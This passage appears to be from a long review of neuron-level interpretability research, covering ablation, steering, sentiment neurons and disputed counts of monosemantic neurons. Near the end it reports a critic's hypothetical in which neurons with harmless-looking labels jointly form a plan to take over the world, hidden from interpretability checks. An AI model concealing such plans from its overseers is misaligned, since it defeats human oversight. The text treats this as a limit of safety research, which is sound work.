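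They showed raters mostly the images likely to affect the result, then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sample. They used an image-and-text model for a first estimate of where each concept appears. They also combined the raters' answers, accounting for the error rate and for how rare the concept is. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost of their main study from $108,000 to $720.

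The study compared several ways of labeling units in two vision models. The best method overall describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This suggests that a single concept often leaves out part of what a vision unit responds to, although a more flexible description is also easier to fit to any unit.

### Would another sample give the same label?

Even a good score comes from a limited sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in December 2025, worked out how far it could be from the true value. (They use the names recall and precision the other way round.) For accuracy, if there are $|C|$ candidate concepts and $n$ randomly drawn inputs, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every concept's measured score is within

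$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. The concept with the best measured score can therefore fall short of the truly best one by at most $2r$. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.02.

For intersection over union, only the images that activate the unit or contain the concept count towards $n$. If there are 500 of these, $r$ rises to about 0.10, and the chosen concept could score 0.21 lower than the best one. That is a lot for a score that rarely exceeded 0.3 in the original Network Dissection experiments. The actual error will often be smaller than this bound, but the bound shows why labels for rare concepts need a lot of data.

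Yan and colleagues also suggest reporting a set of possible labels instead of one. They resample the dataset 100 times, with repeats allowed, and find the best label for the unit each time. They add labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-and-text model to choose labels, gave more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

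They derive a guarantee that the set contains the right concept, but only if that concept is on the list of candidates and beats every other by a clear margin. A unit that responds equally to two concepts would violate the second condition. The procedure also wouldn't expose the illusion found in BERT, because all 100 samples come from the same dataset, and a label that is stable across them could still change in another collection of text.

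### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam's proposal, *Calibrated concept profiles* (November 2026), deals with this by making the choice of inputs an explicit part of the measurement. The method starts with a named concept and measures how every unit responds to it, rather than starting with a unit and looking for a label. Wilam tried it on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for writing code, using Python elements such as the "for" loop.

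1. Generate hundreds of short programs that contain a "for" loop. Draw everything else, such as variable names, length and surrounding code, at the rates found in a large collection of real Python.
2. Generate matching programs where the word "for" appears in another role, for instance inside a comment.
3. For each unit, subtract its average response to the second set from its average response to the first. This removes the part of the response that is due to the word itself.
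4. Express the difference in multiples of the unit's normal spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position. If a unit averages 1.3 on loops and 0.5 on other uses of "for", and its normal spread is 0.4, its entry in the profile is 2.
5. Repeat with newly drawn programs. The difference between the two profiles shows how much of the result is noise.

Each use comes with nine checks. Two test whether an equally large profile appears when the two sets of programs are shuffled together or when one set is split in half, and their results determine whether the profile should be interpreted. The other seven measure how much the result depends on choices such as the length of the programs.

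The profiles were highly repeatable, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 between the two draws (identical profiles would score 1). But changing the proportions of the surrounding features typically changed a profile more than twice as much as redrawing the programs did. A profile therefore describes how units respond to a concept within a stated population of inputs and may not hold for another.

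Wilam defines a concept's carriers as the 5% of units with the largest entries. One set of carriers was for the word "for" in a loop, and another was for the same word in a list comprehension, which is a compact way of building a list. The two sets overlapped by only about 26%, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% between two draws for the same loop. So these units respond to more than the word "for", but they don't respond to all forms of repetition alike.

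The method can't find a concept that nobody has named, and Wilam has so far tested it on only one model and one programming language. A large entry also doesn't mean that a unit is dedicated to the concept, since many of the carriers for "for" loops also carry many other constructs. The carriers do seem to affect the model's predictions. Wilam took the model at the end of its main training and set the carriers for each of 16 constructs to zero. For 14 of the constructs, this increased the error more than zeroing the same number of random units did on average.

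## Does removing or boosting one unit change what the network does?

Wilam set units to zero and measured the model's error. This tested whether the network uses those units, which their responses alone can't show.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the network outputs "bedroom" when the score $0 \times A + 2 \times B - 4$ is above zero. Unit A is the cleaner bed detector, but its outgoing weight is zero. The last five columns give the score, first with both units unchanged and then after each of four interventions.

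| Photograph | A | B | Unchanged | A set to 0 | B set to 0 | 3 added to A | 3 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a bed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Without a bed | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 4 |

Ablating a unit means setting it to a fixed value, so that it no longer depends on the input. Boosting a unit means adding a constant to it or holding it at a high value. Ablating or boosting unit A doesn't change what the network does, even though the ten images that activate it most would all show beds. Ablating unit B stops the network from ever answering "bedroom", and boosting it makes the network give that answer for every photograph.

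Ablating a unit tests whether the network relies on it for the inputs in the experiment. Boosting it tests whether it can change the output, sometimes at values it would never reach on its own. A unit can have an effect in either test without having one in the other.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network depends more on its selective units than on the rest. They measured how selective a unit is for one class of image:

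$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average value on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on airplanes and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the error on test images rose. In a small MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

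Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network's performance, and that studying units by looking at the stimuli that activate them most might be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

Other experiments in the same work removed many units at once. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images were also less affected by the removals than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any one unit.

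The effect of removing a unit depends on the value it is fixed at. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because a unit with a rectifier often outputs exactly zero, so its average may be the more unusual value.

### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialised unit's importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals and also recorded accuracy for each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, has a unit in its conv5 layer that responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

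These figures are consistent because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test images. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 percentage points. Some other classes improved slightly when the unit was removed, which offsets part of this loss.

The same arithmetic explains how selective units can be unimportant by one measure and important by another. In a network with 100 equally common classes, removing a selective unit might lower accuracy by 20 points on only one class, which would lower overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Removing an unselective unit might lower accuracy by half a point on every class, and so by half a point overall. The unselective unit would matter more to overall accuracy, even though removing it has only a small effect on each class.

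Across the conv5 layer, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit tended to do less overall damage, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more damage to the worst-affected class. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but more than half of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The largest drop across 365 classes will look impressive for almost any intervention, so it needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit, both in AlexNet and in a ResNet. This is evidence that units differ from random directions in their effects as well as in what activates them.

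What a unit detects also helps predict which class will be worst affected. A simple classifier was trained on the concept scores that Network Dissection gave to units in three copies of the network. It correctly picked the worst-affected class for 38.67% of the units in two other copies. That is far better than guessing at random among 365 classes, but the classifier was still wrong for most units.

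### Why one ablation can miss a unit's role

Suppose two units both take the value 5 when a bed is present, and a later unit switches on when their sum exceeds 2. Removing either one leaves a sum of 5, so the later unit still switches on. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the later unit depends entirely on the pair. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that if several units redundantly carry a property, removing one of them may have little effect even when the property is critical.

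Ordinary training methods can encourage a network to copy information to several directions. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training, and Morcos and colleagues note that such copying would protect against their loss. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the conv5 layer, removing a single unit from it did much less damage to performance on any class. Network Dissection also matched far fewer of the layer's units to concepts.

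A network can also compensate for a missing unit. If the removed unit was inhibiting a second unit that pushes the output in the same direction, the second unit becomes more active and makes up for part of the loss.

A null result from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no role. It shows only that the network works without the unit on the inputs tested, with every other unit still in place. The measure may also be too coarse to detect the unit's effect, as overall accuracy was for the bed unit.

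Removing units in groups reduces the problem of redundancy. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units gave results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

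Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training score that rewards or penalises the units' average selectivity. Penalising it raised one image classifier's accuracy by over 2%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, and accuracy changed by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the penalty hadn't moved the selectivity from the units to other directions.

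Selective units are thus largely unnecessary for classifying images, at least in these fairly small networks. But a network trained without the penalty may still use its selective units, as the bed unit illustrates. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also found that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the training data.

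### Removing a ski resort, adding a door

In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class test to small groups of units. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network that classifies places. They scored each class by how accurately the network distinguished images of that class from images of all other classes, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%.

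The four units whose individual removal did most damage to "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of the 512 units therefore account for most of this layer's contribution to recognising ski resorts, and removing them barely affects the other classes. The other 364 classes follow the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing all the other units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on new ones, so chance in the ranking can't explain the result.

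They also tested a generator that produces pictures of churches from random numbers. Units in a generator can't detect objects in the picture, because they are active before the picture exists. A unit whose activity coincides with trees might help to draw them, or it might only tend to be active alongside the units that do.

In an image generator, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, and the pictures still looked realistic. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls and windows. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

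The effect of boosting units depended on the location. Forcing 20 units that matched doors to high values at one spot on a building usually produced a door whose size and style suited the building, especially if the spot already had a window. In the sky or on a tree, it was nearly impossible to produce a door this way. Later layers combine these units' values with what the surrounding units represent, so the same values can produce different doors or none. "Door unit" is a fair description of what these units contribute, though their effect on the picture isn't fixed.

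### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known single unit in a language model, described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. The network read one character at a time and updated a state of 4,096 units. When they fitted a simple classifier to this state, they found that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

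A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The network wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", when the unit was set to 1, and mostly complaints when it was set to −1. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

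The sentiment unit summarises sentiment remarkably well, but many other units also carry information about it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of short film-review sentences it rose slightly. On those sentences, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. These results contradict Radford and colleagues' inference that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment sits in that one unit.

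The unit stayed active while the language model processed each review, so this was not an ablation of the model, and other units may have received some of the unit's information. Donnelly and Roegiest also refitted the classifier, so it could use other units instead. Their result therefore doesn't show how much the language model relies on the unit when it generates text.

The reason sentiment ended up on one axis is uncertain. Radford and colleagues suggested that the gates in this type of network, which multiply each unit's value separately, might favour the unit axes, as a rectifier can. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction, not necessarily aligned with one unit, mostly captures sentiment in a range of later language models, and that intervening on this direction changes the output.

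### Pushing one unit in newer language models

Researchers have since steered the output of several transformers by boosting one unit. *TopK Language Models* (2025) did so in models built to keep only the most active units at each step. For example, adding a constant to a unit associated with work turned a story that began "Once upon a time" into one about people on a challenging project at a power plant.

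Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, measured the effect more precisely in ordinary models. They gave five language models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 stocks and asked whether to buy or sell. In each model, they found one MLP unit that steadily shifted the balance of answers in one direction as they raised its value. In four of the five, changing that unit's value could take the model from almost always answering "sell" to almost always answering "buy".

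Park and colleagues used gradients to find the units with the most influence on the choice between "buy" and "sell", then kept the one that gave the most accurate control. They selected it for its effect, regardless of what normally activates it, so the result doesn't mean that the models have a unit for optimism about stocks. In Qwen3-8B, the next three units on the list could also move the answers across the whole range. Balanced evidence probably also makes the answers easier to move, since a fairly small push can decide a close choice.

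In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) instead started from what activates a unit. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and looked for the MLP units in Qwen3.5-4B whose values differed most between the two. After trying several candidates, they chose unit 7515 in layer 9. They boosted it while the model played a character who texts with a friend, and compared the results with those from boosting three random units in the same layer equally hard. Three other language models rated how distant each reply was, from 1 to 5.

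| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random units (lowest and highest of three) | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Unit 7515 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |

Unit 7515 had a clearly larger effect than the random units. But the strongest random unit produced 38% to 48% of that shift, depending on the rater, so part of the apparent coldness comes simply from disturbing the model. The push was large, adding a vector 30% as long as a typical activation vector in the residual stream. In a separate comparison, human judges found the two replies in many pairs about equally distant.

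The boost also had side effects. When asked for 9 times 6, the boosted character answered correctly in only one of three trials and sometimes replied "Who cares about math". Stronger boosts made the replies vaguer instead of colder. Chawla and Dhiman also tried four units from a public catalogue of steering recipes, and none produced the style they wanted. The "Partner" unit, for instance, mainly inserted words such as "partner".

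Boosting a unit can show that it influences a behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour through many units at once. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) adjusted small sets of units across several layers to make three models perform 12 tasks. They needed fewer than 0.1% of the units, and this worked better than adding one direction to the whole residual stream. In a model with 300,000 MLP units, 0.1% would be 300 units, and adjusting them one at a time would not reveal their combined effect.

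## How many language-model neurons have one meaning?

Published estimates range from under 2% of neurons to about 90%, and two very different estimates are for the same network. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as one meaning.

One of Cammarata's examples shows how much researchers can disagree about what a neuron means. A neuron in a language model fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It also appears to respond to some unrelated text, but in many of those cases the next word is "boat". A researcher who reads only the strongest activations would count one meaning, while one who includes the weak activations would count several related ones. Someone who tried to predict the neuron's value at every word from the label "Titanic" would probably do badly and might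 conclude that nobody understands the neuron.

### Counts from 2022 and 2023

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of online research articles, published an early count in June 2022. The article, *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether a different activation function would give language models more readable neurons. The function multiplies each value in a layer by its share of a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1:

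$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Large values suppress small ones. For example, a layer's values (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), while (4, 1, 1, 1) become (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). A feature spread thinly over many neurons can lose most of its strength, which creates an incentive during training to put it on one neuron.

People then looked at text that strongly excited each neuron, and quickly found a plausible hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with the new function. The difference is better evidence than either figure alone, because the same procedure produced both. A plausible hypothesis is easy to find quickly. In the BERT experiment, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions.

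The Anthropic researchers also found signs that the new models still stored some features across many neurons at low strength, then restored their strength with a normalisation step after the activation function. Anyone who looked only at strong activations would miss those features, so the 60% may partly reflect the models storing their messier features at low strength.

In 2023, OpenAI used a language model instead of a human reader to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*).

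1. Show GPT-4 a few text excerpts that excite the neuron strongly, along with the neuron's value at every token, and have it write a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 only that explanation and some other excerpts, and have it estimate the neuron's value at every token. This is called simulating the neuron.
3. Calculate the correlation between the simulated values and the real ones. This is the explanation's score.

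Cammarata, who started the project, now says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable "by our most generous measure". That measure counted the roughly 5,200 neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7 on a mixture of top excerpts and random ones. It was generous because the mixture contains far more strong activations than ordinary text does. Far fewer neurons passed when the researchers scored the explanations on random excerpts alone.

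A neuron could score above 0.7 and still have two unrelated meanings. Suppose it fires equally often and equally strongly on two rare things, and the explanation names only one of them. If the simulation is perfect for that one and zero everywhere else, the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71.

A neuron with only one meaning could also score poorly. GPT-4 might fail to identify the meaning or to express it in a short sentence. Or it might describe the meaning correctly but wrongly estimate how strongly the neuron responds to each word. Explanations written by people scored poorly too, so GPT-4's explanations can't have been the only problem.

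*NeuronScope* (2026), a later method for describing neurons, criticises earlier work for forcing a single description on each one. When a neuron responds to several distinct patterns, that description tends to be too vague to fit any of them well. The neuron would then get a low score even if someone understood it completely and could list its patterns. The 1.7% is best read as the share of neurons whose activity one set of tools from 2023 could predict fairly well from one short description.

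Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, used a different standard and had equally discouraging results. It scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which, Cammarata explains, meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Starting from the concept

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started with a feature of the text, such as its language, and searched for the neurons that carry it. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect the feature from the activations of only $k$ neurons in a layer. If the classifier does well with $k = 1$, a single neuron may be dedicated to the feature. If it does badly with $k = 1` but improves as $k$ rises, the information is probably spread across several neurons.

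"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for more than 100 features in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron fired almost only on French text. But neurons in an early layer that responded to the phrase "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, and only a combination of several neurons identified it reliably.

This fitted a wider pattern in which early layers seemed to represent many features through small, overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers apparently had dedicated neurons for broader properties of the context. The theory of superposition predicts roughly this, since a model must recognise a huge number of particular phrases and any two of them rarely occur together. If the pattern holds generally, a single percentage for a whole model averages over layers that work quite differently.

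Sparse probing doesn't show what percentage of neurons have one meaning, because it can find only the features that researchers choose to test for. It can also make a neuron's meaning look simpler than it is. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns that a neuron found this way may merely correlate with the chosen feature and represent a different concept at its extreme values. For example, a neuron that responds to accented letters would distinguish French from English very well, even though it doesn't represent French specifically.

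### The 2026 audit

Cammarata's October 2026 essay gave much higher figures for two models. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. According to Cammarata, about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, have one main role, though many of these also respond to a few related things. Around 7% have two related roles, and the other 2–4% are still unexplained.

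A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Models such as Qwen3-32B use neurons that multiply two quantities:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the layer's input, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the rectifier. $\text{SiLU}(g)$ acts as a gate, which is open when $g$ is well above zero. If $g = 3$, the gate's value is about 2.9, so the neuron's activation $a$ is about 5.7 when $u = 2$ and about −5.7 when $u = -2$. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so negative activations move the stream in the opposite direction from positive ones. Different kinds of text can also produce positive and negative activations. GPT-2 XL has a simpler kind of neuron whose activation barely goes below zero, so this distinction hardly matters for that model.

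Counting poles gives a higher share with a single main job than counting whole neurons would. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. The other 80–90% of neurons have one main job for each pole, but each could still have two jobs unless its positive and negative ones are related.

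The figures are judgements, made with modern AI tools, about what a neuron's activations have in common. Cammarata warns that they depend on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and most of all on how weak an activation can be and still be included. Weak activations usually add related things, as when a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata is somewhat against using one cut-off for every neuron and prefers to trust each neuron's own range. In some small sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

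That flexibility may suit the study of one neuron at a time, but it makes a percentage hard for others to reproduce. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the percentage, and included it because early readers of the essay felt lost without a rough number.

| Share that passed | Model | What the researchers counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A simulation based on one short explanation correlates above 0.7 with the real values |
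| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, possibly with related offshoots |

Some of the excitement about the essay came from comparing 1.7% with 90%. The newsletter thezvi points out that these figures are not directly comparable. They describe different models, count different things and are based on different standards.

The rise from 1.7% to 70% for GPT-2 XL is more informative, because the network's weights haven't changed since 2019. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the rise must come from how people looked at the neurons and what they accepted as a meaning.

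Part of that rise may be real progress. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the text before each activation, so it missed that the neuron became active when the word "boat" was likely to come next. Better tools would fix errors like this. But some of the rise may come from a looser standard, and we can't tell how much from the percentages alone. To find out, researchers could write new descriptions for the same 500 neurons and score them with the 2023 simulation test. If most of them scored above 0.7, better descriptions would explain most of the rise.

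### The companion paper

Cammarata called the audit preliminary and promised a technical companion, which Tigges and colleagues published on November 10, 2026. They examined a third model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token.

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings by their causes and effects in the network, and call each group a mode. They report that most neurons have either one mode or one that is overwhelmingly more important than the rest. Grouping by cause and effect is a more careful standard than judging what a group of texts has in common. It still allows a neuron to have an unrelated second meaning, as long as that meaning has little effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for "tornado".

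They also tested whether the weak activations matter. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. So in this model, a description of only the strong activations covers most of what the neurons do.

Other models seem to rely on more of their neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, keeping as few neurons as possible on each token without raising the error by more than 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had needed 320 of the 4,096 neurons in its chosen experts, or 7.8%. Gemma 3 models run every neuron on every token, and the smallest needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%.

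The falling share of neurons needed per token supports Cammarata's view that larger models are cleaner, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. If a model needs a fifth of its neurons on every token, descriptions based on the top few percent of each neuron's range may leave out much that affects the model's output.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has the same limitation, since it characterises only rare, strong activations. Its researchers believe from informal checks that weak activations can be just as interpretable, but they leave this untested. They also have no way yet to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

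### How well do the descriptions predict?

Tigges and colleagues gave their written descriptions to a language model, which used them to distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this task fairly easy, so the high score doesn't imply complete understanding. "Places in the American West" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention either. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test of the "Colorado" description.

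In their more demanding simulation test, they removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back values that the judge had estimated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike the 2023 correlation, this measure gives more weight to the activations that matter most to the model. The judge could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard if the descriptions were wrong about what excites them.

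A similar detection test can give a much worse result for an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only its most active neurons at each step. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most. It then used the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Its accuracy was 86.6%, a relative improvement of 43% over an ordinary model with about the same error. The ordinary model must therefore have scored about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

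The 61% and 95% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that Qwen's neurons are much more likely to have one meaning than the ordinary model's. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron, while in the other test GPT-4o-mini wrote each neuron's description from a list of examples. The tests also used different methods to choose examples where the neuron was active.

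High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning either. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific parts, discusses three neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model.

| Neuron | Responds to | Score of its description |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | Web styling and conversational prose | 0.64 |
| 331 | Chemistry, biology and software | 0.79 |
| 543 | Mathematical notation and everyday prose | 0.93 |

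The neuron with the highest score responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, which seem unrelated. A description can predict such a neuron well by listing both kinds of text, or by fitting whichever is more common among the test examples. A cut-off score of 0.9 would count this neuron as having one meaning and reject neuron 331. Yet the subjects neuron 331 responds to (chemistry, biology and software) are, if anything, more closely related than mathematical notation and everyday prose.

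### Counting what a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, broadened the question in November 2026 to include what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as the text that makes it fire.

A neuron's contribution is easier to pin down than it may seem, because its activation always multiplies the same output vector $w$. The activation varies from token to token, but this changes only the contribution's strength and sign. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

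One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking tool and for the Gospel writer. Many earlier studies relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, and such a description of this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output has one clear effect. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$, and someone who interpreted $w$ would infer the opposite of its actual effect.

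*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, both on plain numbers and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. A list of the texts that excite one of these neurons might look like a mixture of sums and questions about time, even though counting forward is a single operation.

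By this standard, Shone and Dunlap found mixed meanings in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. That figure is a share of cases, not neurons, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because it counts meanings as mixed only when a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron whose positive pole adds one concept and whose negative pole adds an unrelated one would have two meanings by most definitions, but it wouldn't count as mixed because it never adds both to the same token.

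Shone and Dunlap also answered two other objections to studying single neurons. One is that later layers might represent the same concept differently, so a neuron's label would apply only in nearby layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other is that models seem to spread facts over many neurons. They found this to be largely true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

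### What the critics dispute

Reactions to the essay split roughly between people who work on interpretability and people who don't. Someone at OpenAI who posts as roon thought it might be remembered "as a major moment in scientific history". Another commenter, quoted by thezvi, observed that many interpretability researchers were calling it merely fine.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Part of his objection is that the definition of a single meaning is loose. The companion paper's modes partly answer this, but they don't determine how different two modes must be to count as separate meanings.

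Even with a perfect definition, Nanda doubts that anyone who has explained some of what a neuron does could ever guarantee that they had explained all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The label "pointed objects" would be correct but wouldn't reveal the plan. So even if a large share of a network's neurons each have one meaning, people may not be able to understand an equally large share of its behaviour.

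Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their labels, the text that activates them, and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, so the labels seem good enough to find relevant neurons without any training. But the neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that the model also holds useful information about harm outside the chosen neurons.

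A neuron could have one meaning across billions of tokens of ordinary text and still respond to something else in a situation the text never covers. The apparent meanings of the BERT units changed even between two ordinary collections of sentences. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the companion paper but points out that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate how models will behave in unexpected situations. A count of neurons with one meaning applies only to the text used to measure it, and the rare inputs missing from that text may matter most for safety.

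## Should single units, directions or larger structures be analysed?

Even if most units have one main meaning, something other than single units might be better to study. Researchers have tried directions that track a named concept, large dictionaries of directions, and structures that span several directions. Studying most of these requires something that studying single units doesn't, such as labelled examples or a second trained network. This makes it harder to tell whether a finding describes the original network or the method used to study it.

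### Directions fitted to a concept

A linear probe is a direction that someone fits to one named concept. The researcher collects activation vectors, written $z$ here, for inputs with and without the concept. The fitting procedure then looks for a list of weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$v \cdot z + b$$

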